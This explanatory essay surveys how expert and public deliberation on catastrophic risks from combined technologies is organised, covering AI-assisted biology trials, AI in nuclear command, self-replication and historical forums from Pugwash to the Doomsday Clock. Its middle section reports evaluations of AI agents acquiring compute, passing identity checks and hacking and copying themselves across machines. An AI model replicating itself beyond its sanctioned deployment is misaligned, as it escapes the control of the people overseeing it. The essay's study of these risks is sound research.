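# How public and expert deliberation about catastrophic risks from combined technologies is organised

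## What combined technology risks are and how deliberation about them works

A combined technology risk is one that arises, or grows, because two or more technologies act together. For example, artificial intelligence (AI) might help an untrained person to work with a dangerous virus, or leave a president with less time to decide whether a nuclear attack is under way. Scientists have met since the 1950s to discuss the dangers of single technologies and, more recently, the dangers of combinations. Governments, companies, campaigning groups and panels of ordinary citizens have joined them. How these groups organise their discussions affects which dangers they examine, whose estimates they trust and whether anyone with power acts on the result.

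A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse, though researchers draw the line in different places. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field that grew out of a research centre at the University of Cambridge, cites thresholds of one million deaths, a tenth of the world's population and a quarter of it. With eight billion people alive, the last of these means two billion deaths, two thousand times as many as the first. Readers therefore learn little from a probability of "catastrophe" unless the forecaster names the threshold. Beard and colleagues reserve the term "existential risk" for human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

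In 2000, well before today's AI, the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote a widely read essay on the idea that technologies might be more dangerous together than apart. The Future of Life Institute, which funds research and presses for AI regulation, presents a current version of this idea in *AI Convergence*. The institute describes how AI can amplify the dangers of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technologies, and criticises policy thinkers for usually examining each technology in isolation. A rough way to check whether a risk is combined is to imagine removing one of the technologies and see how much of the danger remains.

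Three ways of combining technologies come up repeatedly in the discussion. One technology can reduce the skill needed to use another, as AI may do for biology. It can cut the time or human checks involved in using another, as AI may do in nuclear command. Or it can spread another's effects by copying itself, as a program that can hack might do across a computer network.

### Lowering the skill: AI and biology

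Nuclear weapons take a large industry to build, which is one reason few states have them. In *Existential threats beyond the bomb*, Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest (2023) argued that biology could be different. They suggested that language models (AI systems that produce text, such as ChatGPT), small machines that print DNA in the laboratory and robots that carry out routine steps could together give small groups abilities that once belonged to governments and advanced research laboratories.

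Researchers have since tried to measure the AI part of that claim, and on written and computer-based tasks the help is large. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for a virology procedure. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. In another study, reviewed in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it across eight sets of computer-based tasks.

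Laboratory work has given different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on the question. The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

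Only nine of the 153 participants finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers also monitored 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group reached 21 of them more often than the internet group did. A pooled analysis that the researchers added afterwards estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is the useful figure for a biosecurity official, because it means a fivefold or tenfold boost from those models is unlikely.

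Wrong answers from the models may partly explain why they helped the novices so little. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The same article reports that on a difficult virology test, leading experts scored 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Even though the models tested alone were newer, the novices seem to have failed to draw out, or to recognise, much of what the software could supply.

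The laboratory evidence is mixed. UK AISI says that in its internal studies, which it had not yet published in full, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues did not find this link in the one task where enough people succeeded to test for it.

Newer findings from AI developers come from written exercises. Reflection had novices plan the reconstruction of a virus with either its model, Beam, or a rival model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. It also mentions a small sample with one significant outlier, and a trial of that size can rule out very little. Anthropic tested PhD-level biologists in 2026 and reported scores of 0.64 with its model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although even the best plans were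 not fully workable.

The case for alarm is therefore weakest for beginners doing hands-on lab work. It is less settled for people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that they may gain more from AI because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. The models in the large trial are also more than a year old. Help with skills does not translate directly into danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold AI boost in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Without waiting for firmer numbers, the British government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets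 DNA*.

### Removing time and checks: AI and nuclear command

States that fear a surprise nuclear attack would have only a missile's flight time to detect it, assess it and choose a response. Software could speed up each step, but this could remove the pause in which a person notices a mistake. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, which he could not have done if the warning had triggered a launch automatically.

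In a chapter of the book that Beard and colleagues edited, Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke set out six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely. It could automate the launch decision, put pressure on the people who make it, become part of the systems that surround the weapons, compromise the security of information, threaten the integrity of the weapons, or upset the strategic balance between rivals. The Future of Life Institute gives an example of the last: if AI-assisted surveillance makes an arsenal easier to find, that arsenal deters less. A promise to keep humans in control of the launch decision, like the one China and the United States made in 2024, addresses automation but does little to help a person who has to decide in two minutes with bad information.

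Researchers can't run randomised trials of nuclear crises, so the evidence consists of past false alarms, war games and argument. Maas and his co-authors call their six areas hypothetical, but they consider combining AI with nuclear weapons much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than autonomous conventional weapons, whose cost and rate of production limit the harm they could do in the near future.

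### Spreading by copying: programs and mirror organisms

A self-replicating system is an organism, machine or program that makes working copies of itself, such as a bacterium or a computer worm. Causing a thousand explosions takes a thousand bombs, whereas a self-replicating system can produce all its copies from the first one. If the number of copies doubles every hour, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten hours, about a million after twenty, and about 1.1 trillion after forty. Half of all the copies appear in the final hour, so a person who watches the early growth may see nothing alarming until very late.

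Real replicators run out of food, hosts or computers, and defenders destroy copies. Small differences in defence can have large effects. Suppose that every copy becomes two in each generation. If defenders remove half of the copies each generation, the number stays steady. The population dies out if they remove 60%, but if they remove only 40%, it grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, and one copy becomes about 1,500 after forty generations.

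*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines replication by an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) as deploying a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), the agent's application code and the software environment in which it runs. Replication combined with hacking draws the most concern because each copy can do whatever else the original can.

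UK AISI built RepliBench, a set of tests that measure the skills such an agent would need to replicate, including buying computing power and passing identity checks. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time; by summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and staying in place. UK AISI cautions that passing all the component tasks does not show that a model can complete the whole sequence, although a model that fails them probably cannot replicate. Many of the outside services in the tests were simulated, and the UK government (2025) presented the results as "controlled tests, not real-world use". As of December 2025, the institute had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

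*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) later reported a complete cycle in which models copied themselves from one test machine to the next, although the researchers had deliberately made every target vulnerable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still rates the evidence on replication as speculative and conflicting. It bases this rating on two older studies from 2025, one weakly in favour of the capability and the other, the original RepliBench paper, weakly against. Neither shows a model that keeps replicating while it has to find resources and avoid detection. By the arithmetic above, a self-copying program becomes a large-scale danger only if each copy produces, on average, more than one working successor before someone shuts it down, and none of these tests measures that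 number.

Mirror life has been the most discussed biological case since a group of scientists warned about it in 2024. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth predominantly uses one of the two. Chemists can already make some molecules in the opposite form, with possible uses in medicines and durable materials. A mirror organism would be made entirely of such molecules and would reproduce. Nobody has made one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board summarises the fear that natural defences might fail to stop such an organism, and it wants international guardrails in place well before the technology arrives. The danger depends on replication, since a mirror molecule in a test tube does not spread.

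### What counts as deliberation

Deliberations usually rely on evidence of this kind, which is partial and quickly goes out of date. Deliberation is organised discussion in which participants weigh reasons and evidence and may change their minds before they reach a conclusion. Because participants may change their minds, deliberation differs from three other activities that often take place in the same building.

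In expert advice, specialists answer people who have asked for their help. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, for instance, sets the topics of its briefs on the advice of the Secretary-General, consults scientists around the world and publishes a summary. Its members may well deliberate while they draft, but readers take no part in the argument. In a negotiation, the parties arrive with interests and trade concessions, and a diplomat can sign a treaty without changing their mind. A campaign starts from a conclusion, as the Future of Life Institute's campaign to ban deepfakes does. The same institute has also convened conferences at which AI researchers argued over open questions, so each event has to be classified separately, and an organisation's reputation is a poor guide to which kind it is holding.

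Deliberation needs a convener, the person or body that calls the meeting. The process has roughly six steps, though few conveners take all of them and the order varies.

1. Set the question. "Does AI help novices?" and "Does AI help trained biologists?" may have different answers, and a question about AI alone may leave out biology altogether.
2. Choose the participants, and find someone to pay. A combined risk calls for people from at least two fields, who may never have read each other's work.
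3. Test the claimed danger. Here the group has to watch for information hazards, which are risks created by spreading true information, such as the details of a dangerous method.
4. Estimate the probability, often by expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining such estimates from specialists.
5. Involve the public, for example through a citizens' panel, in which lay people study a question, hear experts and write recommendations.
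6. Reach those who decide: legislators, regulators, funders, company boards or the researchers themselves.

The main deliberations since 1955 differ widely in form, and several mix deliberation with advice or negotiation. The earliest was a manifesto, which is strictly campaigning rather than deliberation, but it called for the scientists' conferences that began two years later.

| Year | Convener | Format | Technologies |
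|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein | Public manifesto calling for a scientists' conference | Nuclear weapons |
| 1957 | Bertrand Russell and Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash) | Closed international scientists' conference | Nuclear weapons |
| 1975 | Committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Paul Berg (Asilomar) | Invited scientists' conference | Recombinant DNA |
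| 1976 | City of Cambridge, Massachusetts | Citizens' review board | Recombinant DNA |
| 2001 | US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce | Expert workshop | Nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology, cognitive science |
| 2004 | European Commission | Expert group with published report | Converging technologies, including nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology |
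| 2005 | Cambridge and Newcastle universities, Greenpeace UK and the Guardian | Citizens' jury | Nanotechnology |
| 2008 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Academic conference with a survey of participants | AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology, nuclear weapons |
| 2009 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | Expert panel | AI |
| 2014–2016 | US government | Advisory board meetings and public symposia | Research that makes pathogens more dangerous |
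| 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Invited conference | AI |
| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting tournament with structured debate | AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons |
| 2023 | UK government | International summit | AI, including its misuse in biology and cyber attacks |
| 2025 | Rice University, Stanford University and partners (Asilomar) | Invited conference | Biotechnology, including its combination with AI and mirror life |
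| 2025 | Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and Institut Pasteur | International scientific conference | Mirror life |
| 2026 | UN Scientific Advisory Board | Expert consultation and published brief | Mirror life |

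## Setting the question for one technology or for a combination

A convener's first decision is what to ask. Participants have limited time, and they rarely spend much of it on dangers that the question leaves out. In the debate about nanotechnology between 1999 and 2004, for example, many groups took up nearly the same subject with different questions. Nanotechnology means making or altering things at the scale of atoms and molecules. A small institute, a computer scientist, the US government, the European Commission, a campaigning group and two British academies all considered where it might lead, either on its own or combined with biotechnology and computing. The dangers they raised ranged from machines that would consume the living world to factory workers breathing in fine particles.

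### Joy's argument for relinquishment

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, asked about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together. He was then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Wired magazine published his essay in April 2000.

Joy started from the possibility that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology might all produce things that copy themselves, such as engineered organisms, robots and nanobots (robots the size of a molecule). Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous in the 1980s, had warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, which nanotechnologists called the "gray goo" problem. Joy also feared that genetics could produce a deliberately designed plague, and that robotics could produce a species of intelligent machines that would displace people.

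Joy compared these technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. Anyone building a nuclear weapon needed rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes usually required large-scale work. He expected the new technologies to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals or small groups could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. Companies were also developing the new technologies for profit, which made it hard to imagine governments confining the work to national laboratories as they had with the atomic bomb.

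Joy doubted that anyone could build a defence in time. Drexler had proposed a kind of artificial immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought it might malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. The only realistic option he saw was relinquishment, which means deciding not to develop a technology, or a specified dangerous part of it. For Joy, this included limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

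His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. Checking that people had stopped would require inspecting commercial work, online and on site, on an unprecedented scale, and he expected strong resistance from those who valued their privacy and trade secrets. The precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme, and the convention created no inspectorate that might have caught it.

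Joy's broad question was less about combinations than it first appears. His engineered plague would be almost as dangerous without robotics, as would his runaway nanomachines without genetics. He grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because each might replicate. He did combine them with computing. He expected that by about 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and thought that this power, together with advances in physics and genetics, would let people redesign the world. He said little about how one technology would make another more dangerous, an effect that biosecurity researchers now try to measure for AI.

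### How the critics answered

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real but disputed how much to give up. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nobody could abandon nanotechnology as a whole, because it grows out of many separate efforts to make things smaller, and that a ban would drive the work underground to the least responsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers give up particular designs. They might agree never to build a machine that can copy itself in nature, or one that carries its own copying instructions. Machines that copy themselves would instead have to fetch the instructions from a secure central computer, which could withhold them.

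Kurzweil used the computer virus as his test case, and estimated the damage from viruses at well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He credited this to defences that had developed alongside the attacks. He expected the objection that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, and replied that people would respond far more strongly to something that did. This may be right about average losses, but a catastrophic risk concerns the worst case, and people learned to defend computers through thousands of attacks small enough to recover from.

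Max More, a philosopher and advocate of using technology to overcome human limits, thought that relinquishment could not work globally. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he pointed out that governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although those are comparatively easy to detect. Even Kurzweil's milder version would bind only people willing to accept it. More concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster, so that they would have defences when someone less careful misused them. He did not explain why the defences would arrive before the new dangers the same research might create.

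He also objected on moral grounds. More compared Joy's reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and could win everything. In his view, Joy understated the harm of relinquishment by ignoring the billions of people whom the technologies might save from disease and hunger. More added that he would value the search for knowledge and human progress above relinquishment even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival. Estimates of probability could not settle that disagreement, so a convener who asks only how likely a disaster is will miss part of what divides the participants.

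Michael Dertouzos, who led the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, denied that anyone could make the judgement Joy wanted. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he recalled that engineers had built the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, to save money on computers, but that it succeeded because it let people share information. He wanted research to continue until the fears rested on more than imagination, and to stop if danger became imminent. But if nobody can foresee a technology's consequences, nobody can be confident that it is safe. Waiting is also a poor plan for a self-replicating system, because its early growth can look harmless.

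In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, both men rejected Joy's remedy, for nearly opposite reasons. Kurzweil thought the dangerous technologies were coming and that people could manage them. He argued that nobody has to predict every use of biotechnology to see the danger of any college laboratory being able to make a new pathogen. Dertouzos answered that the ratio of good uses to evil ones follows the ratio of good people to evil people, which stays fairly constant. That reply doesn't remove Joy's worry, because even if the share of people who want to commit mass murder stayed at one in a million for a century, the number each could kill could rise from ten to ten thousand.

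John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote about how organisations use technology, objected to Joy's question in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They thought he had asked what machines would do and left out what people would do about them. Forecasters often make this mistake. In 1974, nuclear experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had around 100. In the late 1990s, genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable until protesters, regulators and shoppers in several countries turned against them.

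Brown and Duguid applied the same reasoning to replication. Organisms and machines need a suitable environment to multiply, and people can alter that environment, as they did by introducing sanitation and tracking infectious diseases. Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerated fears can do harm. Thomas Malthus had predicted in effect that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and the food supply only nine times larger. The population grew about sixfold and food production kept up, but his forecast had meanwhile helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor.

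Brown and Duguid's examples mostly involve slow changes that people could watch as they happened. Farmers were already planting modified crops while the opposition formed, but a fast-spreading pathogen would allow much less time. Brown and Duguid were also too confident about the limits of computers, which they considered almost as far as ever from the language skills and common sense of a five-year-old. They cited a conference in 2000 at which experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. Today's language models have made much of the first claim outdated, and few specialists would now be as sure of the second.

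### A narrow question: the Foresight guidelines

In February 1999, before Joy's essay appeared, a smaller group of twelve people met for a weekend in Monterey, California, to discuss the narrower question of how researchers could develop molecular nanotechnology safely. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for the technology, hosted the meeting with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. Drexler took part, as did the law professor Glenn Reynolds and Ralph Merkle, who had designed the scheme of centrally supplied instructions that Kurzweil favoured.

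Their central rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. To make this possible, they recommended several safeguards that engineers could build into a machine:

- It would depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
- It would need outside signals in order to replicate.
- It would stop working after a set date.
- It would encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble the design and leave nothing for evolution to work on.

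The participants hoped that researchers would adopt the rules voluntarily. Their model was the US National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms), which privately funded laboratories had followed without being required to. They did not endorse a treaty because they reasoned that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology in the hands of the 0.01% who ignored it. Joy joined a later discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to take out insurance, which would give them a financial reason to be careful.

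Because the question was narrow, the group could produce rules that an engineer can check against a design. The rules protect much less against someone who builds a dangerous machine on purpose, since that person can leave the safeguards out. The group also assumed that self-replicating machines of this kind were possible. Neil Jacobstein, one of the twelve, later acknowledged that this assumption needed defending, and he listed it first among the issues for a conference talk in *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*.

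### Two governments ask what convergence is for

In the spring of 2001, American officials began planning a study of NBIC convergence, the idea that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science are merging. The workshop took place that December, and the resulting National Science Foundation report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), addressed how these technologies could improve human performance. The European Commission responded by setting up its own expert group, which submitted its conclusions in July 2004. The group's rapporteur, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, wrote them up in *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004).

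| | US workshop | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Conveners | National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Meetings | One, on 3–4 December 2001 | Four formal meetings, February to June 2004 |
| Question | How can the converging technologies improve human performance? | What are their potential and risks, and how could they serve European needs and policy goals? |
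| Participants | Experts from government, universities and companies | 25 members from the sciences, engineering, economics, philosophy, law and social research |
| Main dangers discussed | Mostly threats from enemies, which the technologies would help to counter | Loss of autonomy, social disruption, surveillance and new weapons |

Five people planned the American study, two from the National Science Foundation and the others from Hewlett-Packard, Sandia National Laboratories and a futures institute. Roco and Bainbridge edited the published volume, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, whose contributors included the politician Newt Gingrich and the sociologist Sherry Turkle. The contributors could disagree about the future, but a title about improvement steers people towards benefits. Nordmann reproduced passages in which the Americans predicted that direct links between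 brains and machines would "ensure military superiority", and that a broad consensus on the ethics of controlling genetics would form in the process. In 2008, the organisers of a US citizens' forum took up the same theme of human enhancement.

One of the ten guiding principles in the European group's instructions was realism, because critics had repeatedly faulted the American report for its sweeping assumptions about what engineers would achieve. The group defined converging technologies as ones that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal", and argued that Europeans should choose the goals deliberately. Its examples were modest: software to process Europe's many languages, treatments for obesity, and buildings that generate their own energy. It wanted social scientists and ethicists to take part from the beginning of a research programme.

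This question focused the group on combinations but excluded many catastrophic risks. The group distinguished risks from the technologies' intended uses, such as people losing skills when machines decide for them, from risks of misuse, including military use, and risks "inherited" from the separate technologies, such as those of genetic engineering. It set the inherited risks aside because other bodies were already discussing them. Under that rule, biotechnology experts would assess the risk of a dangerous engineered virus, but it is not clear whether they or the convergence experts should examine whether software makes the virus easier to design.

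The European group took new weapons seriously. It described drug-delivery particles that could carry lethal agents, biological weapons that target people by genetic traits, and autonomous fighting robots. It recommended a strict separation between military ambitions and European research, and asked the EU to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. But its report has no index entries for self-replication or catastrophe, and the group decided to emphasise the opportunities. It considered arms races and social disruption without estimating how many people might die.

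The ETC Group, a Canada-based organisation that campaigns on technology and corporate power, asked who would own the converging technologies and who would lose from them. In *The Big Down* (2003), it argued that a few companies and governments could gain control over the basic materials of industry and life. It wanted a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials until someone had tested their safety. Critics later made a related complaint about the small group of scholars who define existential risk.

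The ETC Group also warned of "green goo", a combination that most official discussion had overlooked, in which engineers would use living cells as the machinery for nanotechnology. Cells already copy themselves, so engineers would not first have to solve self-replication, the hardest part of Joy's problem. The group was campaigning and had no estimate of how likely such an accident was. But by asking about combinations, it found a possible route to self-replication that a panel on mechanical devices could easily have missed.

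### What became of the self-replicating nanomachine

Chemists and engineers meanwhile argued about whether Drexler's machines could exist. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, objected in 2001 that a machine could not pick up and place atoms one by one because its "fingers", also made of atoms, would be too thick for the space and would stick to what they were moving. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and pointed to enzymes and other molecules in living cells that already assemble complex structures. In a public debate printed as *NanoDebate* (2005), one speaker noted that molecular machines work amid constant random jostling, and said that biological machines may look like tiny versions of ordinary ones but run on a different principle.

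The British government had by then asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering the more practical question of how nanotechnology might affect health, safety, the environment and society, and whether new regulation was necessary. In *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the two academies found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They concentrated on manufactured nanoparticles, which companies were already making, and recommended that factories and research laboratories treat them as hazardous.

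Drexler also changed his emphasis. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, relied on their conclusion that manufacturers do not need general-purpose replicators that can gather their own energy. Manufacturers could instead fix specialised tiny tools together in a factory. A tool removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb removed from its socket. On this view, gray goo would be unlikely to arise by accident, because nobody would build the necessary machine in the ordinary course of business.

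It would also be hard to build on purpose. In an analysis quoted by Freitas and Merkle (2004) in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argues that such a device would have to fit five capabilities into one small package. These include moving through the environment, shielding itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, and carrying a complete set of its own blueprints.

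The Foresight Institute revised its guidelines accordingly in October 2004, though it still considered self-replicating assemblers worth planning for. By 2006 Jacobstein had divided the original question into three. He asked whether existing nanoparticles were toxic. He also asked what people would make with future molecular factories, since cheap and plentiful weapons could be a serious danger even if no machine escaped. He kept the original question, about loss of control, only for autonomous replicators, and worried mainly that terrorists might build one deliberately, though with considerable difficulty.

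Mechanical gray goo remains hypothetical. Joy thought the decisive breakthrough quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020. The academies' answer has therefore held up well for mechanical self-replication. In 2004, an expert who had followed only the nanotechnology debate might have concluded that the whole question of self-replication was settled. Researchers have since returned to it in biology, with mirror life, and in software, with AI agents.

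### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

Three years after writing up the European conclusions, Nordmann published *If and Then* (2007), a general criticism of debates like Joy's. Nordmann objected to a common form of argument in which a speaker first supposes that a technology might become possible, then describes a consequence that demands action now. By the end, speaker and audience have started to treat the supposition as a fact. Joy's argument can take this form: if self-replicating nanomachines are possible, then we must limit research today. Nordmann held that people have a limited amount of ethical concern, and that imagined futures draw it away from existing problems.

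Others had made parts of this argument earlier. In 2001 the media theorist Geert Lovink forwarded the exchange between Kurzweil and Dertouzos to a mailing list and asked why Americans were so passionate about a possible future technology when the takeover of the internet by companies and governments attracted so little interest. The European group had warned that both enthusiasts and critics of brain implants assumed that the implants would work and that everyone would want them. The history of gray goo also supports Nordmann, because for several years people divided their attention between a machine that nobody could build and particles that workers might already be inhaling.

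The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that restricting debate to keep out speculative scenarios would be a mistake. One reason is the size of the possible harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of two billion deaths means an average of two million deaths, more than most present problems cause. Taken alone, this reasoning is too permissive, because anyone can invent a scenario with an enormous death toll and a small probability that nobody can check. More's comparison with Pascal's wager also applies here.

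A better reason to speculate is that some precautions take years to prepare, so conveners cannot wait until the danger is certain before discussing them. Joy reckoned that the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons began roughly fifteen years too late. AI also shows the problem with waiting for proof. In 2001, a discussion of what people might do with fluent, knowledgeable computer programs would have looked like the sort of speculation that Nordmann criticised, but governments now have to make policy for such programs in a hurry.

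Examples don't settle the argument, since nanomachines support one side and AI the other. A convener can, however, assign the two halves of the argument to separate groups. One group of specialists judges whether the technology is feasible and what its early signs would be. The other works out the consequences, and spends more time on them only as those signs appear. Lewis (2009), in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, made a similar proposal for nanotechnology, that scientists should hold a meeting like the 1975 Asilomar conference when self-replicating machines are imminent. That is probably too late if the machines could spread quickly. Acting on an earlier sign, such as a laboratory demonstration of one essential component, would leave more time.

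### How broad to make the question

A narrow question is easier to answer. The 2026 laboratory trial tested whether AI models helped novices with a fixed set of biology tasks, and it produced numbers that others can check and try to repeat. But it could not show whether companies that sell synthetic DNA would have stopped those novices, or whether a robotic laboratory could have done the work for them. Similarly, participants in the Foresight workshop could specify a safe replicator because they were not also trying to decide how nanotechnology might combine with genetics, but this left that combination unexamined.

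Broad questions let participants consider how technologies interact, but the agenda grows rapidly with each technology added. The four NBIC fields form six pairs. With robotics and nuclear weapons added, there are 15 pairs, and 57 possible combinations of two or more technologies in all. No panel can examine them all in a few days, and very few people know enough about more than two of the fields to judge the claims. Participants in a broad discussion therefore tend to make general statements about promise and peril, as happened in much of the exchange over Joy's essay.

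Most conveners would do better to ask about one specific interaction, chosen after a quick survey of the whole list. "Is AI dangerous for biology?" is too vague, but a panel could make progress on "Can this year's AI models help a trained biologist do something dangerous that they could not do alone, and would current checks on DNA orders prevent it?" The second question names two technologies, the people who would use them and the safeguard that might fail.

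The convener still has to leave out other interactions, but can limit the damage by listing them and finding a body to take up each one. The European group recorded that it was setting the inherited risks aside, but instead of finding a body for each, it simply expected expert groups, ethics commissions and campaigners to continue their work.

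## Choosing who convenes, who pays and who takes part

Whoever convenes a deliberation usually chooses the question and the participants, and often someone else pays for it. Governments and the United Nations convene some of the discussions about risks from combined technologies. Scientists' movements, universities, think tanks, philanthropies and AI companies convene many of the others. Each kind of convener can do something that the rest find difficult.

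### Scientists' movements and the Doomsday Clock

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists called on researchers to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 people from ten countries, including Americans, Soviets and a Chinese physicist, met in the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for this first conference. Later conferences kept the village's name, and Pugwash became the first standing organisation of its kind.

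Participants in the Pugwash conferences met in private and spoke for themselves rather than for their governments. A Soviet physicist could suggest a way to inspect weapons tests without committing his government to it, and an American could take the idea home to officials he knew. A think tank in Washington would have struggled to host such meetings, because the Soviet side would have suspected it of working for the American government. Privacy also makes the results hard to measure. Historians credit Pugwash with helping to prepare the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, but governments negotiated the treaty, and nobody knows how different it would have been without the scientists.

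Pugwash also had an advantage that meetings on combined risks often lack, because nuclear physicists from rival countries already knew each other's work.

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947. The clock's distance from midnight represents how close its keepers think the world is to disaster. Each year a board of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies sets the time after consulting a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 the first board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, and explained why in the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

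The board can compare dangers that most panels consider separately. Its 2026 statement raised four worries about biology: mirror life, pathogens designed with the help of AI, state weapons programmes and the decline of public health services in the United States. The board thought the last was perhaps the most immediate. Specialists who met only to discuss AI and biology could easily have missed it.

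The board also looks at how AI affects the other dangers. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), it discusses a statement by the head of US Strategic Command that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems advising that person. The board warns that relying too heavily on software whose reasoning nobody can inspect could be seriously dangerous even if a human makes the final decision. It also worries that AI-generated falsehoods will make it harder for the public to discuss any of these risks.

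The Doomsday Clock attracts attention that a technical report would not, but its seconds to midnight do not measure probability. Nobody can tell how much of the four-second change came from AI and how much from war or climate change, so an official could not use the clock to divide a budget among these risks.

### Universities, think tanks, philanthropies and companies

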